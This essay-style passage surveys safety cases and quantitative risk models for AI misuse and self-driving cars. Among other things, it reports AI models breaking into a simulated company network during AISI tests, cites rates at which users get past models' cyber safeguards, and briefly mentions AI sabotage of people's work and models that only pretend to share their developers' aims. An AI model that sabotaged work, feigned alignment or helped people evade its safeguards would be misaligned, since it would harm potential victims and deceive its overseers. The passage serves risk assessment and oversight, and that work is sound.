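Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing cautious inputs. This works well enough for the number of attempts, where the developer can use the highest plausible figure. Accounting for users who share methods is harder. In the worst-case simulation, every user gains the new method at once, which covers part of the effect of sharing. But the simulation leaves unchanged how many people try and when they start, and a widely reported weakness could well change both.

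When there are many possible routes to harm, a developer also struggles to write a representative set of requests. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the harmful requests that most resemble innocent ones, since safeguards have the most trouble blocking those. If testers cannot get answers to these, they probably cannot get answers to the others. This inference rests on expert judgement, as does much of the evidence in the case. Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and they warn that combining many cautious assumptions could produce constant false alarms.

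### Models of whole attacks

SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to estimate the full risk from cyberattacks that use AI, by multiplying the number of attempts by their chance of success and the damage they would cause. In its six-step method, analysts choose representative scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate the risk without AI, pick measurements that indicate an AI model's abilities, ask experts how those abilities would change each factor, and combine the answers.

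Types of attacker, target and method gave 560 possible combinations, from which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, selected nine scenarios. In each one, the expected yearly loss is

$$L = N\times k\times \prod_i P(s_i\mid s_{i-1})\times D.$$

Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $k$ the number of attempts each makes in a year, and $D$ the damage per success. The product in the middle multiplies the probabilities of the attack's steps, such as getting into the network and then moving around it, each given that the previous step succeeded. Modest help with every step can greatly increase the chance that the whole attack succeeds. An attack with ten steps, each 80% likely to succeed, works 11% of the time. If AI raises each step's probability to 90%, the attack works 35% of the time.

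The indicators of ability were two benchmarks of security tasks for AI models, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine security experts considered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For each factor, they assumed that a certain task was the hardest an AI model could reliably solve, then estimated the factor for criminals with access to that model. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. This is a version of the Delphi method, which aims to limit the influence of the most vocal participant. Language models playing the role of security experts supplied the estimates for the other scenarios.

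Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' estimates. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, the results show how widely the yearly loss could vary. Multiplying the best guesses would be simpler but misleading, because the ranges are often lopsided. In the distribution that Murray and colleagues use for quantities, the average is the lowest value plus four times the best guess plus the highest value, all divided by six. If an expert's best guess is 10 attackers, with a range of 5 to 45, the average is 15. With three such factors, the product of the averages is 3.4 times the product of the best guesses.

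With the best AI models of October 2025, the estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose the most for phishing by amateurs. It fell for espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues suspect that these decreases were partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those used in the estimates without AI, which excluded the large losses.

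Humans and language models also disagreed. In the one scenario that both considered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increased total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

### False precision

A fair objection is that such a model makes opinions look like measurements. Nobody has observed most of these factors, so the result is largely a product of guesses. The ranges don't solve this problem, because they record how uncertain the experts feel. Murray and colleagues compared the width of each expert's ranges with the distance between that expert's best guesses and the group's average. Experts should give wider ranges when they are further from the average. Some did, with a correlation as high as 0.8,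 but for one expert it was only 0.08. Another expert estimated that a factor with AI would be a third of its value without AI, apparently by overlooking the baseline. The method also captures uncertainty about the average loss rather than the full spread of losses, so it probably underestimates risks dominated by rare disasters.

The reply is that a company that releases a model has implicitly judged the risk to be low enough, even if it writes down no numbers, and nobody can check a judgement that it has not stated. When two experts publish the factors behind their estimates, a third can see, for example, that they agree about the chance of breaking in but disagree about the number of criminals. Reviewers can also catch bad numbers. In a trial with only one reviewer, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a security expert, who objected to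 all three.

Some estimates can also be publicly shown to be wrong. One of the models predicts a substantial increase in a certain type of ransomware attack per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies could check for that increase. If they found one, they might not be able to tell what caused it, because AI and criminal habits are changing at the same time.

The nuclear industry had this argument in the 1970s. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants by combining the probabilities of many small failures. A review panel found in 1978 that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary early in 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later involved a small leak and mistakes by the operators. Although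 the study's totals were unreliable, its ranking of the dangers was useful, since it had identified both of these as important sources of risk.

The same distinction makes sense for misuse. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. A range of $1 million to $10 million a year can support a decision if the limit is $100 million, and perhaps if it is $100,000, but not if it is $5 million. Comparing the factors may still help in that case, because it shows which measurement would narrow the range most.

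### The argument from inability

A developer can avoid most of these estimates by showing that its model lacks an ability the attack requires, because then even unlimited misuse would add almost nothing to the risk.

In 2024, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body then called the AI Safety Institute, and others published a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. The developer first describes how a model could contribute to serious attacks, then derives test tasks from these descriptions, chosen so that any model able to contribute could also do them. It decides how to run the tests, including which tools the model may use and how hard the testers should try to bring out its full ability. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that it cannot contribute to the attacks.

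The argument depends on the link between tasks and attacks, and on the testers' skill at getting the best out of the model. A few failures are also weak evidence. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who can pay for a hundred runs could make do with a much lower rate.

The argument has since failed for cyberattacks in AISI's tests. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder tests in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the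 network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives more of the figures:

| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

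Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

These results come from a simulation whose conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The lack of defenders may matter most. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra solved every task in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting software flaws, but only 52% of the tasks in evading detection, compared with 51%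 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, though it concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

A developer might therefore still argue that these models struggle against an alert defender. This is a far weaker claim than inability, since many organisations have no one watching their networks at night. OpenAI has not made the stronger claim. Its "Critical" level for cyber risk covers models that can, among other things, carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. According to Constantin, AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the threshold.

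### What carries the argument now

The argument now depends on stopping people from using these abilities. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, groups current practice into five kinds of measure. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data and train the finished model to refuse. They can monitor its use and control who has access to it. Evaluations before release help them decide whether to release the model, on what terms and with which safeguards.

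There is evidence that some of these measures are improving. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. OpenAI says it repeats old tests to check that fixed weaknesses stay fixed.

A refusal rate alone does not bound the risk. If 8.5% of such requests get through and each try is independent, someone has an even chance of succeeding within eight tries and a 90% chance within 26. Real users may succeed less often, because monitoring can catch repeated attempts and because OpenAI's test consists of requests designed to get around the safeguards. They may also succeed more often, since they can invent methods that are not in the test. Getting an answer is not the same as carrying out an attack,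 so to turn the 91.5% refusal rate into expected harm, OpenAI would need to estimate the other factors, from the number of attackers to the damage they could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, writes that some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore ways to do this.

The speed of the new models also undermines the example of Clymer and colleagues if a developer applies it to cyberattacks. They assume that an attempt takes at least two weeks, but GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day. A one-month response would come too late to stop such an attack. Even the daily safeguard updates in their example would leave time for four consecutive attacks of 5 hours and 18 minutes each, and for many more in parallel. For threats this fast, the safeguards have to stop the first serious attempt, or the developer has to restrict the ability to vetted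 users.

Outside defences can also reduce the risk. Clymer and colleagues note that a developer could argue that society has become more resilient, for instance because defenders use AI to find and repair software flaws. In the formula, this lowers either the damage per success or the probability of success. But the developer does not control these defences, and it would have to show that hospitals and water companies have installed the repairs.

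### Released weights

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers. Clymer and colleagues limit their safety case to models that stay on the developer's servers, and most of its evidence no longer applies once the developer publishes the weights. The developer can then no longer ban accounts, monitor conversations or make people switch to a repaired version. People can also retrain their copies to stop refusing requests.

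In the uplift model, $E(t)$ then shrinks towards zero for everyone as soon as one person shares a copy without safeguards. In the invented example, the added harm rises from $3.5 million back to $25.5 million a year. A response window no longer bounds the risk, because nothing the developer does can affect the copies.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model would hold up better after the model's release than monitoring or bans would. However, Clymer and colleagues report that people have gotten around current methods of erasing knowledge from trained models. They consider it an open question whether filtering the training data works, because much dangerous knowledge also has harmless uses.

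A developer that wants to publish weights therefore has to rely on the model's inability to cause the harm or on society's resilience to it. Inability is harder to show for a released model than for a hosted one, because other people can keep improving the released model with further training and better tools. The tests need a margin for those improvements, which the developer has to choose in advance. If AISI had based this margin in April on how long it expected Zero Energy to last, the margin would have been too small.

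Stealing a hosted model's weights has the same effect as publishing them. The bound on the model's risk no longer holds once somebody copies the weights, even if the model passed every test of its safeguards. The evidence for that bound therefore has to cover the developer's computer security, including whether it would withstand an attack by a model like the one it protects.

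## How is the evidence joined into one argument?

Fleet records can bound the motorway assistant's crash rate, a theorem can cover its braking, and testers can measure how long it takes to defeat its camera. Each result addresses only part of the total risk, so makers combine them in a safety case, which sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects them. A reviewer can then challenge each step.

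The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Offshore oil companies followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and most recently the owners of high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The regulator sets a goal, and the company has to argue that it meets the goal. This suits technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, but it means the company writes the argument for its own product.

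### A short case for the driving assistant

Suppose the maker fits the assistant with a new camera that is harder to tape over. All the figures here are invented. The top claim is that the improved assistant will cause at most 3 × 10⁻⁷ serious crashes per hour, with 95% statistical confidence. The context restricts this claim to one version of the software, on divided motorways, over the next year. It also fixes the definition of a serious crash and the crash limit, which the maker set before looking at the data.

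The maker has records of a billion hours with the old camera and has tried out the new one with a group of customers. It divides the top claim into a sub-claim for each kind of use, because the new camera should change only one of them.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Serious crashes per hour of all driving, at most | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper use is safe enough | 94 crashes in the fleet records | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | Some cars failed to report their crashes |
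| Unintentional misuse (inattention) is rare or mild enough | 59 crashes in the fleet records | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ | Drivers trust the new version more and look away more often |
| Intentional misuse (defeating the monitor) is rare enough | 100 crashes in the fleet records, and a trial in which the new camera removed at least 44% of this risk | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ | Drivers find another way to defeat the camera and post it online |
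| Total | | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | A use that belongs in none of the rows |

The argument is the reasoning from the table's rows to the top claim. Every hour of driving belongs to exactly one row, so the three rows' upper bounds add up to an upper bound on the total. The table relies on four statistical bounds, three from the crash counts and one from the trial. Each holds with 98.75% confidence, so all four hold together with at least 95% confidence. The maker also has to state the case's assumptions, such as that next year's drivers will resemble last year's and that the new camera does not change how the car steers.

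The sum leaves out people who want to hurt someone. Long (2026) observes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers usually argue about intended use rather than adversarial use. The maker could argue that the assistant adds nothing to what the steering wheel and accelerator already allow a driver who uses the car as a weapon. The maker would need a separate claim about how much effort it takes outsiders to break into the software, and no crash count can support that claim if nobody has tried yet. A safety case that omitted these claims would have to exclude such drivers and break-ins from its top claim.

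Many engineers draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has a different shape for claims, strategies, evidence, context and assumptions. The diagram makes some gaps in the argument easy to see. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises a published template for AI and cyberattacks that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of attack. The template gives no argument for why the test results would establish that claim.

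A defeater is a reason the argument might fail, and different defeaters affect different parts of the case. Insurers' records showing 130 crashes in proper use would contradict the first sub-claim. A radio that often breaks in a crash would make the maker's count unreliable. If the customers in the trial knew the maker was watching them, the trial could be accurate but still be poor evidence of what other drivers will do. A good case records the defeaters its writers considered and how they dealt with each. Any left unanswered are residual doubts, and somebody has to accept them or pay for more evidence.

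### From a hazard to a trained network

The new camera relies on a network that recognises whether the driver is watching the road, so the case needs an argument about a learned component. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides a pattern for that argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages that run alongside development. A failure at any stage can send the developers back to an earlier one.

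In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) work through the method for a network that finds stop signs in camera images.

| Stage | What the developers do for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|
| Scope | Start from the hazard that the car misses a sign and enters a junction at speed, and require the detector to find any stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
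| Requirements for the network | Turn this into a score that the network must reach, and list the rain, fog, glare and other conditions in which it must reach it |
| Data | Specify which images are relevant, accurately labelled, balanced between signs and complete |
| Training | Record each choice of model and method, with the reason for it |
| Verification | Test on images that the developers of the network have never seen |
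| Deployment | Check that the network still meets the requirements inside the car |

The first requirement has to come from an analysis of the whole car. The analysts decide how many missed signs per thousand miles would be acceptable, for instance by comparing the car with a careful and competent driver. They combine this with the number of signs the car will encounter, its speed, its worst braking performance and the number of images it gets of each sign. They also require false reports of a stop sign to occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the network to place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

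These numbers mean little without the rest of the car. At 30 frames per second, a 1% rate of false detections would produce a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the braking software has to wait until several frames show a sign. The car's safety also depends on whether testers apply the 95% requirement to each sign separately or average it over all signs. If it applies to each sign, the car gets many good views of every sign. If it is an average, a network could pass even if it never detected one sign in twenty, perhaps because those signs were faded.

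The second stage scores networks by mean average precision, a standard measure that combines missed objects, false detections and errors of position. In the example, a network must score at least 0.90. A network can reach that score despite a bad result on one of these if its results on the others are good, so Paterson and colleagues require the developers to show that any network reaching 0.90 also meets the original requirements.

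Six features describe the conditions: rain, fog, the angle of glare, the level of light, how much of the sign is hidden, and how badly it is damaged. Each has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations, and the data should include every one that can occur. In the example, the initial data fall short because they include too few pictures of heavy rain, so the developers add artificial ones. The images come from Germany, so the developers also have to remove signs that do not exist on British roads. The car's camera is a different model from the one that took the pictures, which they justify by comparing the two cameras' performance. A reviewer can object to any of these decisions. For example, artificial rain might lack the smears that wipers leave on a windscreen.

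For verification, a separate team collects deliberately difficult images, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. The team may over-represent such cases because it is trying to find failures. The network's score on these images therefore does not estimate how often it fails on the road, and the safety case needs other evidence for its bound on crashes. The tests also cover misuse only in part. The listed conditions include a sign that is 50% hidden, but a sticker designed to fool the network may hide far less of the sign and do more damage.

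AMLAS covers only the learned component, not the system around it. Hawkins and colleagues treat the acceptable level of risk as an input that must come from regulation, experts or comparison with an existing system. AMLAS is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning. Paterson and colleagues exclude large language models from their main focus because nobody can specify such a model's function as narrowly as finding stop signs.

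### What the vehicle standards add

ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, applies a similar sequence to road vehicles. It connects the learned parts to two older standards, ISO 26262 for faults in electronics and ISO 21448 for harm that occurs without a fault. Carmakers have to trace dangerous behaviour of the car to errors in the learned part's output, use this to derive safety requirements, and manage data sets through their own life cycle of requirements, checks and maintenance. They also have to present an assurance argument for the learned part and consider measures for cars in service. Under this standard, a network that often overlooks drivers' eyes behind sunglasses would count as a safety problem even if every chip and line of code worked as designed.

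UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. It was the first standard written for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so the motorway assistant, which needs a watchful driver, falls outside its formal scope. It prescribes no design and no acceptable crash rate. Most of it lists topics that a safety case must address, including misuse, maintenance, passengers who behave unexpectedly and road users who are not in cars. The company may argue that a topic does not apply, but it can't leave the topic out. This helps reviewers notice hazards that the company forgot. The standard also requires an independent assessment, and indicators that would show if part of the argument proves false once the vehicle is in service.

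### How doubt adds up

Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims, all of them necessary, and a reviewer has 95% confidence in each. This is confidence in the Bayesian sense. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60.$$

If the ten claims are not independent, confidence in the whole argument can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is lowest when no two claims can be wrong together, because their 5% chances of error then add up. It is highest when the errors always occur together, for example because every claim depends on the same crash database. A reviewer who doesn't know how the claims are related can count on only 50%. To guarantee 95% for the whole argument, each claim would need 99.5%.

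Real cases have many more than ten claims. If a case rests on a hundred independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%. In the other 63%, at least one claim is false, which breaks the argument, and the reviewer can no longer learn anything about the risk from it. The system may still be safe for other reasons or because it has a large margin, so 63% is not the probability that it is dangerous.

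Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues worked out in 2011 how much harm such doubt could conceal. Suppose an assessor has 99% confidence, again in the Bayesian sense, that a protection system fails at most once in a billion demands. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. The assessor has said nothing about the remaining 1%, so in the worst case it belongs to a system that fails every time. With doubt $x$ and claimed failure probability $y$, the expected probability of failure on the next demand is

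$$E[p]\;\le\;(1-x)\,y+x\;=\;0.99\times10^{-9}+0.01\;\approx\;0.01.$$

On its own, the claim of one failure in a billion supports an expected failure probability of only about one in a hundred. Nearly all of that figure comes from doubt about the argument, so improving the design to one failure in a trillion would barely change it. To support an expected probability of one in a thousand, an engineer needs more than 99.9% confidence in the argument, however good the system is supposed to be.

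Operating experience reduces this figure quickly. A system that always fails would give itself away on the first demand, so even a short run without failures rules out the worst possibilities. After $n$ independent demands without a failure, the worst remaining case is a system that fails about once in $n$ demands, which is bad enough to matter and good enough to have survived the test. The bound then becomes approximately

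$$E[p]\;\lesssim\;y+\frac{x}{1-x}\cdot\frac{1}{e\,n},$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. A thousand demands bring it down from 0.01 to 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. Getting it to 2 × 10⁻⁹ would take 3.7 million. As with Zhao and colleagues' calculation for self-driving cars, a modest test excludes terrible systems, whereas excluding slightly bad ones takes very long. The result also assumes that the test demands resemble the real ones, which is hard to defend when users are looking for the demands that make the system fail.

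An upper limit on the probability of failure also helps. If engineers could prove that a simple mechanical backup keeps this probability below 10⁻⁴ whatever happens to the main system, the 1% of doubt would contribute only 10⁻⁶ to the overall failure probability. The proof may be wrong, so some doubt remains about the backup too.

A second argument for the same claim, based on different evidence, can also reduce doubt. If a proof and a long test each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, both will be wrong in one case in 10,000. But both often depend on the same specification. If there is a 0.5% chance that the specification omits a dangerous situation, the combined doubt cannot fall below 0.5%. The reviewer would then do better to spend money on checking the specification than on a third argument.

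### A score of 0.18

A safety case can fail even when its arithmetic is simple and correct. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives an example of statistical reasoning in which an organisation with a risk threshold of 0.25 considers an AI system acceptable because its estimated score, based on tests and field data, is 0.18.

The comparison doesn't state the uncertainty in the score. Suppose the score is the share of test cases in which the system made a harmful error. Both 18 errors in 100 cases and 180 errors in 1,000 cases give a score of 0.18. But the 95% upper confidence bound is about 0.26 with 100 cases, so the system fails, and about 0.20 with 1,000, so it passes.

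A reader also can't tell from the 0.18 how much harm to expect. If it is a probability, the reader needs to know whether it is per request, per user or per year, and what happens to people when the event occurs. An 18% chance per year that a customer receives a confusing letter is very different from the same chance that somebody dies. If it is a weighted average of ratings for privacy, accuracy and security, it is not a probability, and a system that is excellent at two of these and dreadful at the third could still score well.

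The example only illustrates a type of reasoning, and the paper's more detailed patterns call for a confidence interval and for carrying the uncertainty in each measure through to the result. But the paper's review of 112 studies found the same weakness in real work. Safety cases for AI often claim that a system is no worse than some baseline without defining how safe the baseline is or setting a numerical limit. At most a tenth of the studies connect their claims to monitoring after release.

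The paper's case study shows how hard the question of harm is. In a government pilot, a language model replaced one of the two people who score companies' bids for contracts. On 200 invented bids, the inconsistency between the two reviewers was 2.8% with the model and 3.0% without it, against a limit of 5%. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows the correct scores. A model with the same bias against small companies as the human reviewer would agree closely with that reviewer. Consistency is some evidence of reliability, but it doesn't rule out unfair decisions, which are the harm in this case.

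### What AI developers have published

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers of the most capable models use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough, either voluntarily or under regulation. OpenAI has since adopted the term. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), the company argues that no frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good results, should continue without structured safety documentation. The document gives guidelines for future safety cases and does not claim that a particular model is safe. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

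OpenAI's guidelines are more specific about who reviews a case, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜. The case has to cover how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk separately and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the training run. Auditors and the internal safety committee get access to the case. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

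Most of these reviewers work for the company whose model they are judging. Individual vetoes reduce the risk that a majority overrules one worried expert, but they don't help if all the leaders are under the same commercial pressure. The dissenting report will be most useful if its author's career does not depend on the people it criticises.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) describes safeguards for the research, internal use, and public release stages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that models in training have no internet connection and that the company can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's document also covers incident response and disclosure.

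The 35-second response time would make a good sub-claim, because an outsider could test it by giving the order and timing the response. But neither a response time nor a veto is a limit on expected harm, so the sub-claim supports a claim about risk only in combination with others. The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, so the case also needs evidence that monitors notice dangerous behaviour in time, and that a model cannot do serious damage before they notice.

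Anthropic has come closer to stating a conclusion about risk. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. The company judged this risk very low but not negligible. An internal team that had not written the report reviewed it, as did METR, an independent evaluation group. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with all of the reasoning.

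Writing "very low" is more honest than inventing a number, but readers interpret the phrase differently. In the 1950s Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, asked colleagues what they had meant by "a serious possibility" in a report they had all approved. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. For a catastrophe, one reader might take "very low" to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million. A one-in-a-hundred risk would be intolerable in any industry with an established limit, so the two readers could accept the same sentence but disagree about whether to release the model.

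Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to using safety cases to decide how fast AI development proceeds. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers will therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements, and under strong pressure to continue they will tend to approve. Companies would then carry on as before, with the reviewers' approval. Westover also points out that blocking the release of dangerous models does not prevent thieves from stealing a model, or the recipe for it, from inside the company.

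OpenAI's guidelines partly meet the last point, since they apply to training as well as release, but they do not meet the first. If no convincing argument exists, a strict reviewer would have to reject every case, which would in effect ban the most capable models. Westover also considers this possibility and lists a pause that lasts too long among the smaller drawbacks. Reviewers' strictness can be observed, for example by counting how often they refuse a case or send it back.

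### Looking for reasons to believe

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, objected to safety cases in 2011 because, she argued, they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will collect the tests it passed. Leveson argued that they should try to show that it is unsafe, to find hazards while they can still change the design.

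The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod is the best-known example of this problem. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors and officials had drawn up a safety case for it between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. The main contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. A competent analysis would probably have revealed the danger that fuel could leak onto a very hot pipe.

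Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having the people who operate the equipment write more of them, and calling them "risk cases" to change the writers' attitude. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reports that the Ministry of Defence and others later considered risk cases and rejected them. It criticises AI researchers for since reviving the idea, as a second document to set against the safety case, without discussing this history.

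The paper's main criticism of safety cases for frontier AI is that developers write them too late. They train a model, test it for dangerous behaviour, and argue that it is safe to release because they found none. An aircraft, by comparison, is safe because engineers made careful decisions at every stage, and its test flights are only part of the evidence for that. A case that begins after training can't affect the choice of training data or methods, and it easily turns into what the paper calls "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

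The paper also finds the list of hazards inconsistent. Some definitions of catastrophic harm begin at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard even before it causes that much harm, and developers who count only catastrophes may overlook smaller accidents that would have served as warnings.

The paper proposes starting the safety case at the beginning of development. Developers would keep a log of hazards, try to eliminate each one, reduce the risk of those they cannot eliminate, and record who accepted the remaining risk. The paper's sample argument applies this process to two hazards (models that help people make weapons of mass destruction and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims), using evidence from before, during and after release. For harms so large that any probability seems unacceptable, the paper recommends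 keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of further protection is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because if the possible harm is infinite, no cost is grossly disproportionate and developers could never stop adding protection.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* comes from supporters of safety cases, and one of its three authors, Ibrahim Habli, also helped to develop AMLAS. Their remedies are plausible, but there is little evidence that they work. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopted safety cases because they seemed sensible, not because studies had shown that they prevent accidents. Such a study would be difficult because governments usually introduce safety cases after a disaster, along with new inspectors and equipment, and a later fall in accidents cannot be credited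 to any one of these changes.

Psychologists have tested some of these practices separately. In 1984, Charles Lord and colleagues asked people to evaluate studies of the death penalty. Asking them to be fair did not reduce their bias, but asking them to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had reached the opposite result did. This supports listing defeaters, because describing what would prove a claim wrong is a similar exercise. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported that groups found better solutions when a member truly disagreed than when someone had been told to play devil's advocate. A company that assigns a dissenting report might therefore get more from it by choosing an author who already doubts the model.

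These experiments involved volunteers rather than engineers with a product to release. A more direct test would be to plant errors in real safety cases and count how many the reviewers find. Murray and colleagues did this on a very small scale, and a security expert objected to all three probabilities they had falsified. Developers could run such tests now and use the share of errors that reviewers miss to put a measured figure on one of the doubts in the case.

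## Does the proof stay valid after release?

The safety case for the motorway assistant covers one version of its software, on divided motorways, for one year. During that year the maker will probably update the software, and drivers may find new ways around the camera. The evidence in the case may then no longer apply to the cars on the road.

### Four kinds of change

The most obvious change is updating or retraining a component. When developers retrain a network to recognise one more type of lorry, they adjust parameters it also uses to recognise everything else, so it can get worse at recognising other things. In 2025 Waymo recalled its software after one of its cars slowed for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* limits the defect to software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to that of 5 November. If that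 is right, no amount of driving with earlier versions could have revealed the defect. But according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the recall update fixed the problem, because most of the violations happened after it.

The environment can change without the maker doing anything, for example when a road authority closes a lane overnight. Users' behavior can change too. In the worked example, the assistant exceeds its limit if drivers defeat the attention monitor in a little over 0.15% of hours instead of 0.1%. One popular video could cause that, even if the software hasn't changed since the maker tested it.

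Connections to other systems are easier to overlook. Srivastava therefore evaluates a "configured system", meaning a model together with its tools, permissions, data sources and safeguards. A chatbot that explains a shop's refund policy becomes a different system once someone lets it pay refunds. The tests of the model's answers may all still be accurate, but none of them covered the risk of losing money through wrongly paid refunds.

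### Why the miles do not add up

Suppose version A of a self-driving car drives 270 million miles without a death, and its successor, version B, drives 5 million without one. Together they reach the 275 million miles that RAND calculated a car would need to show that it matches human drivers. But B's own record supports only an upper bound of 6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per mile, which is 55 times the human rate. Adding the miles assumes that the two versions are equally safe, which the maker has not shown.

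Throwing away A's record would be wasteful if B is nearly the same car. Zhao and colleagues therefore extended conservative Bayesian inference to two versions. As before, the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that A's death rate is at or below the engineering goal $\epsilon$. The assessor now also states a confidence $\phi$ that B is no worse than A. The least favourable distribution now has three points:

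- With probability $1-\phi$, A is almost perfect and B is just over the limit $p$.
- With probability $1-\theta$, both versions are just over the limit.
- With the remaining probability, $\phi+\theta-1$, both are exactly at the goal.

After $n_A$ and $n_B$ miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that B meets the limit is at least

$$\frac{(\phi+\theta-1)(1-\epsilon)^{n_A+n_B}}{(\phi+\theta-1)(1-\epsilon)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-\theta)(1-p)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-\phi)(1-p_l)^{n_A}(1-p)^{n_B}}.$$

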